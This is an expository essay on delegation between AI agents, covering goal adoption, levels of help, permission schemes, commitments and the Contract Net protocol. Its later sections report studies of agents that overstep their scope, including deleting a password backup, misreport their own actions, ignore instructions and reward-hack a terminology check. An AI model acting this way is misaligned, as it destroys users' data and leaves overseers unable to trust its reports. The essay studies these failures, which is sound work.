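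Lopez y Lopez calls the first four powers circumstantial because they come from the agents' abilities and situation. The other four are institutional and come from the norms of a society, which here means a system of agents with shared rules. "Rewards" means that A has already kept a norm, perhaps by reporting errors in a common glossary, and now claims the free translation that B owes it in return. It doesn't mean that A pays B for the translation.

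Lopez y Lopez describes three degrees of generosity in supporting a friend. B may help unconditionally, only if helping hinders none of its own goals, or only if the goals it hinders are less important than some limit. With a limit of 5, B would accept a translation that hinders goals of importance 4 and decline one that hinders goals of importance 6. The same three degrees apply to returning a favour. Lopez y Lopez suggests that this may explain how some groups form, since members can exclude an agent that refuses to help or never reciprocates.

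The institutional grounds depend on B's interests more than they appear to. B obeys an authority only while it has a reason to remain in the society. The main reason is that the other members' duties serve goals that matter more to B than the goals its own duties hinder. B may also stay because a member could block an important goal if it left, or to help a friend there, return a favour, or do something it has already decided to do. B may therefore obey an order even when it gains nothing from the task, provided that it still wants to belong.

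The main advantage of the institutional grounds for the delegator is that they require less knowledge. A needs a fairly accurate picture of B's goals and how much each matters to threaten B or propose an exchange, but needs to know only the norm to claim something that the norm already requires of B. Norms also protect the adopter, because if B has broken a rule, it can compare the task A demands with the penalty the rule sets and refuse anything beyond that penalty.

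A can also use the grounds to compare plans. Lopez y Lopez calls a plan "feasible" if A can do each part itself or hand it to a supporter, an agent that owes A a favour, or an agent with a duty to do it. A plan is "risky" if some part has nobody to do it, though a suitable agent may still arrive in time. A cautious agent might try supporters before invoking norms, and bargain or threaten only when both fail. Lopez y Lopez also imagines an opportunist that starts with threats and does its own work only as a last resort.

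Oddly, none of the eight grounds listed is simply that both agents want the same result. This is Castelfranchi's cooperative motive, the one that gives the adopter the least reason to cheat.

### Working out an exchange

Suppose that A wants the Italian notice and B wants a report that only A can write. Let *a* be the goal that A wants from B, and *b* the goal that B wants from A. I_A measures how important something is to A, and H_A(b) is the set of A's own goals that it would hinder by achieving *b*. I_B and H_B(a) are the same for B. Lopez y Lopez's condition for an exchange is then:

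- for A: I_A(a) > I_A(H_A(b))
- for B: I_B(b) > I_B(H_B(a))

In words, each agent must value the goal it gains more than the goals it hinders by doing its part.

Suppose the notice is worth 8 to A, and writing the report would hinder goals worth 3. A is willing, since 8 is greater than 3. The report is worth 5 to B, but a translation by 18:00 would make B late with another client's job, a loss of 6, so B refuses. A then moves the deadline to 20:00, which lets B finish more of the other job first and reduces its loss to 4. B now accepts, since 5 is greater than 4. The later notice may be worth less than 8 to A, but the exchange still suits A as long as the notice is worth more than 3.

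The condition lets each agent use its own scale, so neither has to decide whether an 8 for A is more than a 5 for B. This makes the condition easy to apply, but an exchange can meet it and still be rather unfair. Lopez y Lopez recognises that agents may need to negotiate the worth of what they exchange, but leaves the techniques for doing so outside the thesis.

A also has to guess B's side of the calculation. If A puts the burden of the 18:00 deadline on B at only 4, it will expect B to accept, but B will refuse. The refusal is useful to A, particularly if B explains it, because A can then change the deadline instead of looking for another translator.

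The condition leaves out the chance that one agent will not do its part. If B translates first and believes that A will write the report with probability p, B's expected gain is 5p. Translating means a loss of 4 for B, so it should accept only if p is greater than 0.8. An exchange that would benefit both agents can therefore fail for lack of trust, even when each has judged the other's goals correctly.

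### Whether helping pays

A designer could build the reasons above into an agent, but they don't establish whether helpful agents do well among agents that only take. Cesta and Miceli (1996) used simulation to examine this question in *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance*. They compared four attitudes, solitary, parasite, selfish and social, which differ in how self-sufficient an agent is and whether it gives help. Social agents seek help and give it. The simulated system tolerated exploiters without dangerous consequences, and self-sufficient agents did better than those that depended totally on others or exploited them.

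In the same year Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo tested the social strategy under harsher conditions, again with agents on a grid. Their exploiters asked for help and never gave it, while the social agents always gave help. According to *Benevolent Agents* (Mohamed and Huhns, 1998), the social strategy held up, and the lack of filters against exploiters endangered the system more than their presence did. *Coexisting agents* (Cesta and Miceli, 2001) reported three sets of experiments in which the social attitude was again generally robust, though some forms of exploitation were more dangerous than others, depending on the environment.

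The experiments are encouraging because they show that a population of helpers can survive some freeloading, but they don't show that a self-interested agent would choose to become a helper. The agents had fixed attitudes, so a social agent could not become an exploiter when it saw exploiters doing well. The task also needed no coordination, and each agent could in principle manage alone.

Sen (1996) assumed that agents in an open system will serve their own interests, and looked for strategies and environments in which cooperating is the best selfish action. In his experiments, as Mohamed and Huhns describe them, agents help only those that have helped them before or can help them later, and in the long run they do better than purely selfish agents. This kind of reciprocity is one possible way to filter out exploiters. Sen also argued that traditional, deterministic rules of reciprocity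 are inadequate. One reason is probably that some agent has to help first.

Mohamed and Huhns simulated agents that carry boxes across a grid to a target. Benevolent agents move obstructing boxes aside for the agents behind them, while other agents walk around the boxes. In one layout, where agents could reach the target only if some boxes were moved, the benevolent agents finished in 308 moves and the others never finished. In a layout with 31 boxes and a way around the obstacles, benevolent agents averaged 435 moves over three runs and the others 577. Including the extra lifting and putting down, the totals were about 523 and 639 operations, so helping still saved effort.

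With 3 agents and 21 boxes, the benevolent group did slightly worse, averaging 245 moves against 219. That difference may be due to chance, because runs ranged from 117 to 187 moves even in a fourth layout, where no agent ever had to move an obstacle and the two groups therefore behaved identically. Still, it makes sense that clearing a path is worth less when few others will use it.

These runs measure what a whole group gains when all its members help, not whether helping benefits the individual. Mohamed and Huhns argue that it does, because if the society does well, its members must be doing well too. The default settings of their later simulator, in which drivers meet a mattress in the road, suggest otherwise. Driving around the mattress takes 5 clock cycles and removing it takes 10. A driver who removes it loses 5 cycles and saves 5 for each driver behind who would have gone around it.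 The group gains if there are at least two such drivers, but each driver would do better still if somebody else removed the mattress. Mohamed and Huhns add that benevolence may encourage others to be benevolent in future. That could make up for the driver's loss, but only among agents that notice good examples and respond to them.

### Agents trained to follow instructions

If B is a language model trained to be helpful, it will usually translate the notice without a fee, a threat or any proof of A's authority. This may not count as adoption. On Castelfranchi's account, a system does not adopt a goal that its designer writes into it, because the system has no real choice. An agent can adopt goals from orders and norms, but only if it could disobey and has some motive for complying.

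A trained model such as B partly fits both descriptions. It did not choose its general disposition to follow instructions, but the specific goal of producing an Italian notice comes from A's request, and B pursues it because A appears to want it. If B stops when it learns that A has cancelled the request, that seems enough to say that B adopted the goal, at least on the functional reading of mental terms. However, B may not have weighed whether to adopt it.

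Tomašev and colleagues apply the "zone of indifference", a concept from the study of human organisations, to AI agents. The zone is the range of instructions that someone who accepts an authority will carry out without thinking critically about them. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the zone's limits in current AI systems, and that the model complies with any request that doesn't clearly violate those limits.

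The danger grows with the length of the delegation chain. Suppose A asks B for an Italian notice that fits on one page, and B asks C to shorten the text by a third. C cuts the longest sentence, which is the warning for people with asthma. Each request was harmless by itself, so no agent had a reason to refuse, but the notice no longer does what A wanted. Tomašev and colleagues fear that agents with a broad zone of indifference will pass on such mismatches like "unthinking" routers. They want agents to have "dynamic cognitive friction", the ability to notice when a request is technically safe but ambiguous enough to need a challenge or a human check.

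The argument is convincing about the risk, but its remedy is hard to apply. If C questions every cut, the notice will miss its deadline, and if C questions only the cuts that seem important, it must already understand what the notice is for. A could help by telling C the purpose of the task, so that C knows the text is a safety warning and not an advertisement.

Lopez y Lopez's agents check what power the other side has and where that power ends. A model that complies this readily lacks that protection. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a model's reluctance to refuse may be the same whether a human or another agent is asking. If so, its compliance is closest to unconditional support among the eight grounds, but extended to everyone instead of a circle of friends. In the Rome simulations, helpers without filters were the ones at risk from exploiters. Simulated agents on a grid are weak evidence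 about language models, but helping without filters has the same weakness in both cases.

A builder can test which reasons affect a particular model by giving B its own task and deadline, then having A ask for help that would make B miss the deadline. If B helps anyone who asks, even when it will miss its deadline, offers and threats are irrelevant and B needs some protection. If B's answer depends on A's authority or on what A offers in return, A can reason about B much as Lopez y Lopez proposed.

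Even if B readily complies, it may not pursue the goal A has in mind. Tomašev and colleagues point to reward misspecification, where designers train a system on an imperfect measure of what they want, and to reward hacking, where the system exploits loopholes in the measure. If training rewarded B for passing an automatic terminology check, B might, without any hidden motive, produce a notice that has every approved term but is almost unreadable.

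According to Tomašev and colleagues, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden goals that they would pursue against their users' instructions. They expect this to change in economies where agents act for different people and organisations, whose objectives other agents may not know. B would then have a good reason to turn A down, because working on A's notice would take time away from its owner's work. The exchange condition would apply again, with B's numbers based on its owner's priorities, and A would have to know whom B works for to make a sensible offer.

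## How much is handed over and how much help is given

Agent B has agreed to translate the safety notice, but A still has to decide how much of the job to spell out, who judges when to act and who checks the result. B has to decide whether to do exactly what A asked or something else that might serve A better. Falcone and Castelfranchi analysed both sets of choices in 1999, and many of the complaints users now make about AI agents concern one or the other.

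### How closely to specify the task

In closed delegation, A believes it has specified the task completely and expects B only to carry out elementary actions. A could tell B which sentence to translate first, which glossary entry to use for each technical term and where to save the file. In open delegation, A leaves part of the task unspecified. It might name an abstract action, such as "translate this", or only a result, such as a correct Italian notice by 18:00, and B has to work out the rest. Most requests fall between the two, and the agents may disagree about where. If A thinks "translate this" covers only the text and B thinks it includes the labels on the diagram, they have agreed to different tasks.

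A can also leave the timing open. If A says "Publish the notice if a customer reports a fault", B has a condition to test but still has some discretion, because it must judge whether a particular message counts as a report. If A says "Publish the notice if it becomes necessary", B must also decide what would make publishing necessary.

A delegator may prefer openness because it saves effort, or need it because it lacks the skill to plan the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress that the delegator also doesn't know what conditions the adopter will face. At noon, A can't know that the manufacturer will rename a part at 15:00 or that the publishing system will reject a long headline. Instructions for every such event would take longer to write than the translation, and would still miss some. B, however, will see these events as they happen. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that delegating to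 an autonomous agent always involves some openness, since the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions.

Open delegation therefore hands over planning and choosing as well as translating. A needs to trust both B's Italian and its judgement, and it can hand over just the parts of the job it trusts B with. If B writes well but judges urgency poorly, A can leave the wording to B and set the deadline itself.

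### Who checks the result

Checking an action means verifying that its relevant results hold. A can do this itself, leave it to B, give it to a third agent such as C, or skip it. In the example, A knows no Italian, so it could confirm little more than that a file of about the right length had arrived on time. B can check its own work with little effort, but will probably overlook any error that comes from its own misreading of the English. C would catch more of these errors, but A would then have to rely on one more agent. Skipping the check makes sense when checking would be more trouble than the errors it would prevent.

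Falcone and Castelfranchi note that the arrangement may be implicit in the agents' roles or past dealings. This is convenient, but A may then assume that C is checking while C assumes that B already has.

A can also check the work while B is doing it. *The human in the loop of a delegated agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001) treats control as feedback combined with intervention. If A sees each paragraph as B finishes it and can overrule B, A keeps much more control than if it sees only the final text.

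### How these choices set the adopter's autonomy

B's autonomy from A in the task grows as A specifies less, checks less or hands the checking to B, and leaves more decisions to B. If B has executive autonomy, it may only carry out a plan that A has laid down, while planning autonomy lets B choose its own plan for A's goal.

In the 2001 theory, autonomy also includes the freedom to reopen negotiations. Even if A has dictated every step, B has some autonomy if it may reply that an 18:00 deadline rules out a proper check and ask for another hour. A single overall "level of autonomy" can therefore mislead. For example, A might leave the wording entirely to B but inspect every paragraph, or dictate the wording and never look at the result.

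Either agent can adjust the arrangement later, in either direction. Falcone and Castelfranchi trace A's adjustments to a crisis of trust, and B's to disagreement with the trust that A has placed in it. For instance, B may discover that it can't judge the medical terms and hand those decisions back.

Even if B is competent and loyal, the more freedom it has to solve problems and choose between alternatives, the more likely it is to do something that A did not expect.

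### Levels of help

B can adopt less than A delegated, more than that, or something different. Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2024), in *Redefining User Expectations*, list the levels of help in the Rome theory, including some missing from the 1999 paper. The table applies the main levels to the notice.

| Level of help | What the adopter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the delegator asked | B translates the English text as it stands |
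| Sub-help | Only part of what the delegator asked | B translates the warnings but not the instructions for returning the product |
| Overhelp | More than the delegator asked, without changing its plan | B also writes a short version for text messages |
| Critical help | Achieves the relevant results by a different plan or action | B updates last year's approved Italian notice instead of translating the new one |
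| Critical overhelp | More than the delegator asked, by a different plan or action | B updates last year's notice and writes the short version |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest that the delegator overlooked, in place of the task | B sees that the English notice names the wrong batch, stops translating and asks the manufacturer for the right number |

The type of help B gives depends on how open the delegation was. If A asked only for a correct Italian notice by 18:00, B gives literal help even if it updates last year's version, because A left the method open. The same update would be critical help only if A had asked B to translate a particular text. A delegator can therefore sometimes reduce departures from its instructions by specifying less.

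The levels of help don't run from worse to better. If B notices the wrong batch number but translates it faithfully, it has given literal help, and readers will keep using a dangerous product. If B gives hyper-critical help, A may have no Italian notice at 18:00, and if B was wrong about the batch, A will have gone without the notice for no reason. To go beyond the literal request, B must be able to reason about A's goals, plans and interests and come up with alternatives.

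Hyper-critical help is also hard to fit to the definition of adoption, which requires B to have a goal because A has it. The batch number case does fit, because A wants to avoid misleading readers and only failed to see that this notice would mislead them. But an agent that acts for an interest A would not recognise as its own is deciding what A ought to want rather than adopting A's goals.

### When well-meant help causes conflict

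Falcone and Castelfranchi define a collaborative conflict as one in which the adopter means to help but the delegator objects. They set aside conflicts caused by misunderstandings or by the adopter's competing goals, and find two main reasons for the delegator to object.

One problem is that B's help can endanger A's goals. B sees only its own part of the plan, so its help may be poorly coordinated with the other agents' work. If B updates last year's notice while C is waiting to compare the Italian with the new English text line by line, the lines won't match and C may reject a good notice. If B also checks the technical terms, it duplicates C's work. The agents may also disagree about results. For example, B may replace an official phrase with plainer Italian so that readers act sooner, while A knows that the regulator accepts only the official phrase.

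The other ground for conflict is role. Suppose B corrects a badly worded warning in the English original. The correction is right and nothing goes wrong, but only the safety officer may change that text. A good result doesn't settle this kind of conflict, because A objects to B having made the decision at all.

Falcone and Castelfranchi think most of these conflicts end quickly, because B means well and A has normally entitled B to take some initiative. This entitlement means both know that A is committed not to oppose the initiative or be surprised by it. That assumption seems reasonable for colleagues who know each other, but it is less safe when a user has just installed an agent.

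In *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2024) of the Rome group asked 84 visitors to an exhibition building in Rome to take two virtual tours chosen by a small humanoid robot. In the literal tour, the robot picked the most important works from the visitor's favourite period. In the critical tour, it also considered important works from other periods and the visitor's tolerance for crowds. On a five-point scale, visitors liked the critical tour better than the literal one (3.52 against 3.17) but were less satisfied with the robot's behaviour on that tour (3.48 against 3.82).

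This fits the idea that people can welcome a result and still object to how the helper reached it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The critical tour had a significant advantage only among visitors who took it first, although the discussion section describes the effect as independent of order. For the question about behaviour, visitors compared the robot's choice with the artistic habits they had stated, so a robot that departed from those habits was almost certain to score lower. The program also simulated crowds with visual and background noise, so some visitors may have preferred a tour just because it was quieter.

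### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is for B to ask before it departs from the request. Let q be the probability that A would object to the change, L the loss if B makes an unwelcome change, and k the cost of asking. If A's answer is reliable and B would otherwise go ahead, asking is worthwhile when

qL > k

Suppose k is 5 and q, the chance that A would object to a change, is 10%. If the change is to the wording of a warning and the loss from an unwelcome rewording would be 200, the expected loss is 20, which is more than k, so B should ask. If the change is to a file name and the loss would be 10, the expected loss is 1, so B should make the change without asking. But B has to estimate q, and an agent that has misunderstood what A wants will probably put it too low.

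B can instead deliver what A asked for and attach its better idea as a proposal. This works well for overhelp and critical help, where A loses little by getting the literal version first. It works less well for the wrong batch number, since a hurried A might publish the literal version without reading the proposal. A preview of B's plan would let A object before B does any work, but reading the preview takes up part of the time that delegation was meant to save.

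A could also prevent that conflict in advance by telling B that C will compare the texts line by line, but this would make the briefing longer and might disclose confidential plans. Or A could specify the task more closely, which reduces surprises but makes less use of the local knowledge that was a reason for open delegation.

### Limits that software can enforce

Besides giving instructions, a software delegator can restrict what the adopter is technically able to do. The usual tool is OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives a token, a digital pass that specifies what it may access and for how long. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that OAuth suits AI agents poorly because a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, agents can come up with actions that nobody listed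 in advance, and a chain of agents needs nested tokens.

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, describe several forms of delegation that a system should support. All of them could apply to the notice:

- Full delegation lets B do anything that A may do.
- Scoped delegation might let B edit safety notices but not budgets.
- Conditional delegation might let B work only from inside the company's network.
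- Temporal delegation would end B's access at 18:00.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits how far B's authority can travel. With a bound of 0, B may not pass it on. With a bound of 1, B may pass it to C, but C may pass it no further.
- Group delegation takes effect only if enough people approve, such as two of three safety officers.

Their design stores these relations in a graph and checks it at each request. An agent may open a document only if the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the document belongs, and a chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a human who may open the document. In their example, a user called Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. When the hour is up, the agent loses access to Bob's folder, but Bob does not.

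Another way to withdraw authority is to revoke an agent's credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed digital credentials that tie an agent's actions to a responsible human for a limited time, and a shared registry of revoked credentials. If A cancels B's credential at 16:00, a publishing system that checks the registry will reject B at 16:05, but the cancellation will not retract a notice B published at 15:55.

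### What permissions leave out

Ramil and colleagues list three abuses of authority: using a permission the agent never received, spending more than its budget, and acting after its time has run out. A program can detect all three by comparing the action with a record, but it has no record of what A intended. If B may edit safety notices until 18:00, B can also soften a warning or overwrite last year's notice and still pass every permission check.

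Even a rule that each agent in a chain must have narrower authority than the one before it requires knowledge of the work, because somebody has to decide whether "edit the warnings" is narrower than "edit the first page". Ibrahim and Li leave that judgment to whoever writes the policy for each field.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports the gap between permission and intent in a study of 20 computer science undergraduates. The students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files, run commands and send messages. When the task was to draft and send an email to a professor, their trust was lowest, at 3.10 out of 5, and their wish to approve actions was highest, at 4.65. The paper uses "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an agent whose only fault was acting beyond what the user would have authorised. Students felt it even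 when they rated the output as successful.

The task told the students to have the email sent, so the agent was arguably giving literal help. The students seem to have wanted the agent to send the email only after they had seen it, but the permission to send left out that condition. A check of coursework before submission had higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction. Pochampally and colleagues therefore think that the combination of an irreversible action and an outside audience matters more than the stakes alone. That is plausible, but a small study with one email task can't separate those causes from other aspects of writing to a professor.

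In a larger test, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when nobody is trying to mislead them. It recorded about 7,500 runs on 500 harmless requests that an agent could fulfil without touching anything off limits. In one request, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, some project files and an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup.

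Three coding products that act fairly freely overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model behind it. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole difference. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. The overstepping rates may be somewhat high because the automatic judge raised some false alarms in one type of scenario.

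Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating the permitted scope in the request helps. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, removing that statement raised the rate for Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 from 0.0% to 17.1%, with similar rises for two other models. When they varied the scenarios more widely, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points. Stating the scope probably helps, but the 17.1-point rise greatly overstates how much it would help on an ordinary request.

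### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader study of how delegation to AI agents goes wrong. It counts a delegation failure when an agent departs from the user's expectations about how to carry out a task, even if the task succeeds. It excludes outages, general complaints and cases where the agent wasn't capable enough.

The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drew up categories by hand from 120 posts that described failures, then used a language model to find six more categories. A model-based classifier labelled the whole collection. Against human labels on 95 posts, its precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.66, so its labels were usually right but it missed about a third of the failures. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers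 sorted into 23 categories and seven groups.

| Group | Share of instances | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its own actions (10.3%) |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Expanding the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Claiming too much certainty (3.6%) |
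| Exposure of information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | A single category |

These are shares of complaints, mostly from communities interested in coding, and don't show how often agents fail. To learn more about how often they do, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026 and asked them whether they had experienced short scenarios from five of the categories. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the one from Reddit. Of the 17 people asked about agents that defer to a mistaken user, 15 had met the problem, although it made up only 1.4% of the Reddit instances. With 14 to 17 people per category, the survey figures are rough too.

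### How the complaints compare with the levels of help

Several categories of complaint resemble levels of help that the user did not want. Stopping too early (4.5%) resembles sub-help, and expanding the task (7.5%) resembles overhelp. Ignoring an instruction (13.0%) or departing from the expected procedure (11.5%) is at best critical help, if the agent still produces the result. The nearest category to hyper-critical help, though not a close match, is poor planning (1.8%), which includes plans that redefine the user's goal. By this rough matching, about 38% of the complaints concern an agent that did less than, more than or something other than what the user asked.

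Another 4.2% concern agents that took a serious step without asking, and 0.8% concern agents that stepped outside their role, for example by making changes when their job was to advise. These correspond to Falcone and Castelfranchi's conflicts over who may decide. The posts don't show whether the agents were trying to help, because users can see what an agent did but not why. They also leave out most of the overhelp that users welcomed.

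Much of the rest does not fit on the scale. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, is not giving any degree of help. Misreporting instead affects who should check the work, since an adopter that checks its own work can pass on a false report. One user found that an agent had left a file unchanged after claiming to have updated all 15. An agent that defers to a mistaken user gives literal help when critical help was needed, so users suffer from too little initiative as well as too much.

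The survey also favours asking when an agent is in doubt. Participants rated the seriousness of needless questions at 1.93 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for bypassing a security control, although a rating of one scenario may not capture the annoyance of fifty questions a day. They also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the categories. A delegator that relies on noticing failures as they happen will therefore be least protected against the most serious ones.

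The most common long-term change participants described, at 36%, was giving the agent better instructions. Many would tighten permissions after an agent overstepped its authority, or check its work by hand after it misreported something. People who had experienced a failure tended to favour instructions and checking, while those who only imagined one were more inclined to change permissions. Checking seems a sound choice, but better instructions may help less than people hope, since stating a scope achieved little in Qu and colleagues' more varied scenarios.

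## Making an agreement that both agents can rely on

Instructions and permissions determine what agent B may do with the safety notice, but A can't tell from them whether B will have an Italian version ready by 18:00, or whether A will hear in time if B can't. A needs an agreement for that. Researchers disagree about whether an agreement between artificial agents consists mainly of the right beliefs and intentions on both sides, or of a public relation that holds regardless of what the agents think.

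### What strict delegation requires

Strict delegation is delegation by explicit agreement. Falcone and Castelfranchi list only four conditions that must hold beforehand. As in weak delegation, A wants the translation, believes B can produce it and prefers to get it from B. B must also believe it can produce the translation. Weak delegation requires A to believe from the start that B will deliver in time, because A relies on what B does anyway and has to predict it. Strict delegation does not require this belief beforehand, because A is about to ask B and can wait for the answer.

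Once the agents have agreed, six more conditions hold. Three are the remaining conditions of weak delegation: A expects B to deliver in time, counts on B for the translation and no longer plans to produce it itself. The other three concern B:

- B is socially committed to A to produce it.
- B believes that A wants it.
- B intends to produce it for A.

A and B must also mutually believe all ten conditions. Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. The lower levels of this mutual belief matter in practice. For example, if B doesn't know that A has stopped looking for another translator, B may think it can drop out at 17:00 without doing much harm.

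Strict adoption is the same agreement from B's side. B takes on the task, and A knows this and accepts it. Strict delegation and strict adoption cannot exist without each other. If A has strictly delegated the translation to B, then B has accepted A's request and so has adopted A's goal, with A's knowledge. If C offers to check the technical terms and A accepts, C knows that A is now counting on the check. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this single relation a contract.

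### Social commitment

Castelfranchi developed the notion of social commitment in 1995 to connect the intentions of individual agents with the actions of groups and organisations. If B merely intends to translate the notice and then finds something better to do, A has no claim on B. A social commitment from B to A gives A the right to check on B's progress, demand the translation, complain if it doesn't arrive and, in some cases, claim compensation. B has a duty to deliver and has acknowledged A's rights.

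A social commitment also differs from a commitment that a group shares. A, B and C may all be committed to getting an Italian notice published, but that doesn't mean B owes A a translation. Castelfranchi argued that a theory must explain how one agent commits itself to another before it explains how a group commits itself to anything.

The rights remain even if B changes its mind. If B stops intending to translate at 15:00, the last of the six conditions fails, but A can still demand the translation.

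### Commitments as public relations

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, keeps the duties but drops the requirements about what the agents believe and intend. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) defines a commitment as a relation in which a debtor owes it to a creditor to bring about some condition. Each commitment also has a "context", the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. For A and B, the context might be an online marketplace for translations.

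A later essay, Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems*, makes commitments conditional. Leaving out the context, B's commitment to A might be:

C(B, A, A sends the final English text by 13:00, B delivers the Italian text by 18:00)

B is the debtor and A the creditor. The third term is the condition and the fourth is the promised result. If A sends the text on time, B owes the translation unconditionally. B discharges the commitment by delivering, and violates it if 18:00 passes without a translation. If A never sends the text, B owes nothing.

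The agents can do six things with a commitment:

| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes on the commitment | B tells A that it will translate the notice |
| Discharge | The promised result comes about | A receives the Italian text |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | B tells A that it is dropping the job |
| Release | The creditor or the context frees the debtor | A no longer needs the notice and lets B off |
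| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | D takes over and now owes A the translation |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | A hands the notice over to E, and B now owes the translation to E |

Singh uses "delegate" more narrowly than the Rome theory does. In the Rome theory, A delegates by relying on B, whereas in Singh's sense B delegates by passing its duty to D. In the 1999 paper, the new debtor (D) or the context makes this transfer, but in the later essay the old debtor (B) may make it. The difference matters to A because its estimate of B's reliability doesn't apply to D.

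Castelfranchi and Singh also disagree about when a commitment begins. According to Singh, Castelfranchi wants the creditor to accept a commitment before it exists, since otherwise an agent could commit itself to harming somebody and a threat would count as a commitment. Singh replies that refusing such a commitment wouldn't prevent the harm, and that ordinary offers bind before anyone accepts them. A customer can ignore a merchant's offer at first and buy the goods later. If the offer took effect only on acceptance, we couldn't describe the merchant's position in the meantime, although the merchant is already bound. If acceptance matters, the agents can make it part of the condition. For example, B can commit to translate if A commits to pay on delivery.

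Singh seems right about offers, but an offer that A has not answered is not yet strict delegation, because B doesn't know that A is relying on it.

Singh would also let a debtor cancel a commitment at will and let the context, such as a marketplace, decide the consequences. If a merchant cancels an order because a tsunami has destroyed the factory, and refunds the customer, the marketplace may impose no penalty. If the merchant cancels because the price has risen, the marketplace may expel it. This respects the debtor's autonomy, but a commitment then protects A only as well as the context does.

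### Whether private beliefs can be part of an agreement

Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* gives the main argument for keeping beliefs and intentions out of the definition. Earlier agent languages defined messages by the sender's state of mind, so that a promise, for example, expressed an intention to keep it. In an open system, where agents have different builders and owners, nobody can check whether the sender has that intention. Singh adds that even full knowledge of how an agent works would not be enough, because existing theories don't assign a unique set of beliefs and intentions to a given program. This means that nobody can enforce a standard that requires sincere promises.

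Singh treats sincerity as another public claim. When B promises the translation, it commits itself both to the translation coming about and to intending to produce it. A can't observe B's intention, but if B tells another client at about the same time that it won't work on the notice, A can hold the contradiction against B.

Mutual belief is also hard to establish by exchanging messages. If B sends A a yes, B doesn't know whether the message arrived, so A confirms. A then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each further message adds one level of belief but leaves the next level uncertain. *Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) cites a 1984 proof that agents can't reach mutual belief if messages may get lost or delivery times are uncertain. Singh adds that mutual belief is fragile, since a doubt at the hundredth level would destroy it, though in real life such a doubt wouldn't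 free B from its promise.

These points apply most strongly to theories that build commitments out of mutual beliefs. Falcone and Castelfranchi don't quite do this, because they list the social commitment separately. But their contract still requires ten mutual beliefs, so A and B could never make such a contract by email if the definition is taken literally. A designer can require only that B accepts and A confirms. A then knows that B has taken the job, and B knows that A is counting on it, which is enough for both to act sensibly.

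Jennings, however, argues that one can't tell from behaviour alone whether agents are coordinating. His example, from the philosopher John Searle, is a group of people in a park who all run to the same tree. They may be strangers getting out of the rain or dancers performing a piece, and the movements could be identical. This is a good argument against looking only at movements, but Singh also looks at what the agents have told each other and at the conventions that give those messages their meaning, which would show that only the dancers have made commitments.

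A better reply for the mentalist side is that A needs to predict what B will do, as Singh's own airline example shows. An airline sells 120 tickets for 100 seats. It is committed to every passenger, although it can't have the goal of boarding them all, and it pays compensation if too many turn up. The example does show, as Singh intends, that commitments and goals are different. But a passenger who has to be on that flight should find out about the overbooking and arrive early, and the commitment alone gives no reason to do so. Singh accepts that a commitment is more likely to be effective if the debtor has a matching goal.

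Public commitments can be hard to check too. In *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, Baldoni, Baroglio, Singh and colleagues (2015) point out that an agent can work out the state of a commitment only from events it can observe. They count a protocol as verifiable in a given setting only if every creditor can tell whether the debtor has delivered. Since A can't judge the Italian, it could make B's commitment verifiable by having B promise a text that C has approved and having C send A its verdict.

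For agents with different owners, the public definition is the better basis for deciding whether B has broken an agreement. But A still has to judge B's intentions and abilities to decide whether to prepare a rough version from its phrasebook as a backup.

### Announcing, bidding and awarding

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes one of the earliest procedures by which programs make such agreements. Reid Smith tested it on a simulated network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic. The delegator is the "manager" of a task and the adopter is its "contractor". Any program can manage one task while being the contractor for another.

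To have the notice translated, A would first send an announcement to every agent or only to likely candidates. The announcement briefly describes the task and gives the requirements a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and the deadline for bids. A might describe a 400-word safety notice, require English and Italian, ask each bidder when it could finish, and set the deadline at 12:30.

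Agents that meet the requirements rank the announcement against others they have received, and bid when they are idle. B bids, says it could finish by 17:00, and can add that it will need the list of approved terms. A may award the contract as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid, without waiting for 12:30. The award contains whatever B needs to begin, in this case the English text and the list. A does not notify the losing bidders, because that would add a great many messages.

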